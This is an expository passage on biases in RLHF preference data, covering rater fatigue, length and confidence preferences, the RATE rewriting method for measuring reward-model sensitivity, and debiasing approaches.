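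Working conditions could turn a rater's state into a confounder. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that these conditions can change what raters notice, tolerate and reward, and that raters who work under the same conditions may change in the same way. Suppose fresh raters choose the more careful answer 70% of the time and tired raters choose it 50% of the time. If a company schedules all its programming questions for the end of the shift, its reward model will learn to reward care less in programming. Hiring more raters for the same shift wouldn't correct this, but scheduling the questions at random would.

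### When the rater is simply biased

A rater who favours long answers will favour them whichever prompts they receive, so random assignment doesn't remove this preference. It is an effect of the text on the choice, and a reward model that scores long answers higher is predicting that rater correctly. Fradkin and colleagues' estimates suggest the effect can be large. For a user with average tastes, one standard deviation of extra length was worth slightly more than raising an answer's accuracy score from 7 to a perfect 10, an improvement that won only 57% of the time. If developers think length shouldn't count, they have to treat it as a nuisance attribute, for instance by training for counterfactual invariance.

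Confidence can be more harmful than length because it hides mistakes. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, gave several language models hidden instructions to answer assertively or cautiously. Crowdworkers, who had not written the prompts, marked which answers contained factual errors. The researchers checked a smaller sample themselves, about 60 answers per style. These figures exclude refusals:

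| Hidden instruction | Answers with errors, according to crowdworkers | Answers with errors, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |

The crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. Assertiveness is a property of the text that changes how people read it, though Hosking and colleagues call it a confounder. The instructions changed more than tone, since cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. That would explain why the researchers found fewer errors in them, but not why the crowdworkers reported more.

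Rewriting an answer can test whether a reward model has picked up such a preference, but the rewriting may change other things too. *RATE* (2024) illustrates this with a property that should be irrelevant, whether a text starts with a vowel. When a language model rewrote one such text to start with a consonant, its score rose from −7.6 to −5.6. But the rewrite had also corrected typing errors, and when the language model rewrote the new version to start with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6. *RATE* therefore compares the first rewrite with the second, so that side effects common to both cancel. Across several reward models and datasets, its estimates differed substantially from those obtained by comparing the original with the first rewrite.

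Other researchers try to prevent the problem during training. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) aims to make reward models rely less on cues such as length and style. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) tries to isolate the hidden features that reflect people's true preferences, then trains the reward model only on those. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that most work on robust reward models addresses features of the answers. Removing the influence of length or style wouldn't reveal whether a doctor or a patient had asked about a drug.

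For that, they suggest asking users to explain their choices, or inferring their aims from background information and earlier conversations. Developers could also show the same two answers to the prompt's author and to random strangers. A confident style could sway both the author and the strangers, whereas an unstated purpose would influence only the author's choice. Part of any difference between their choices would still come from strangers misunderstanding the prompt.
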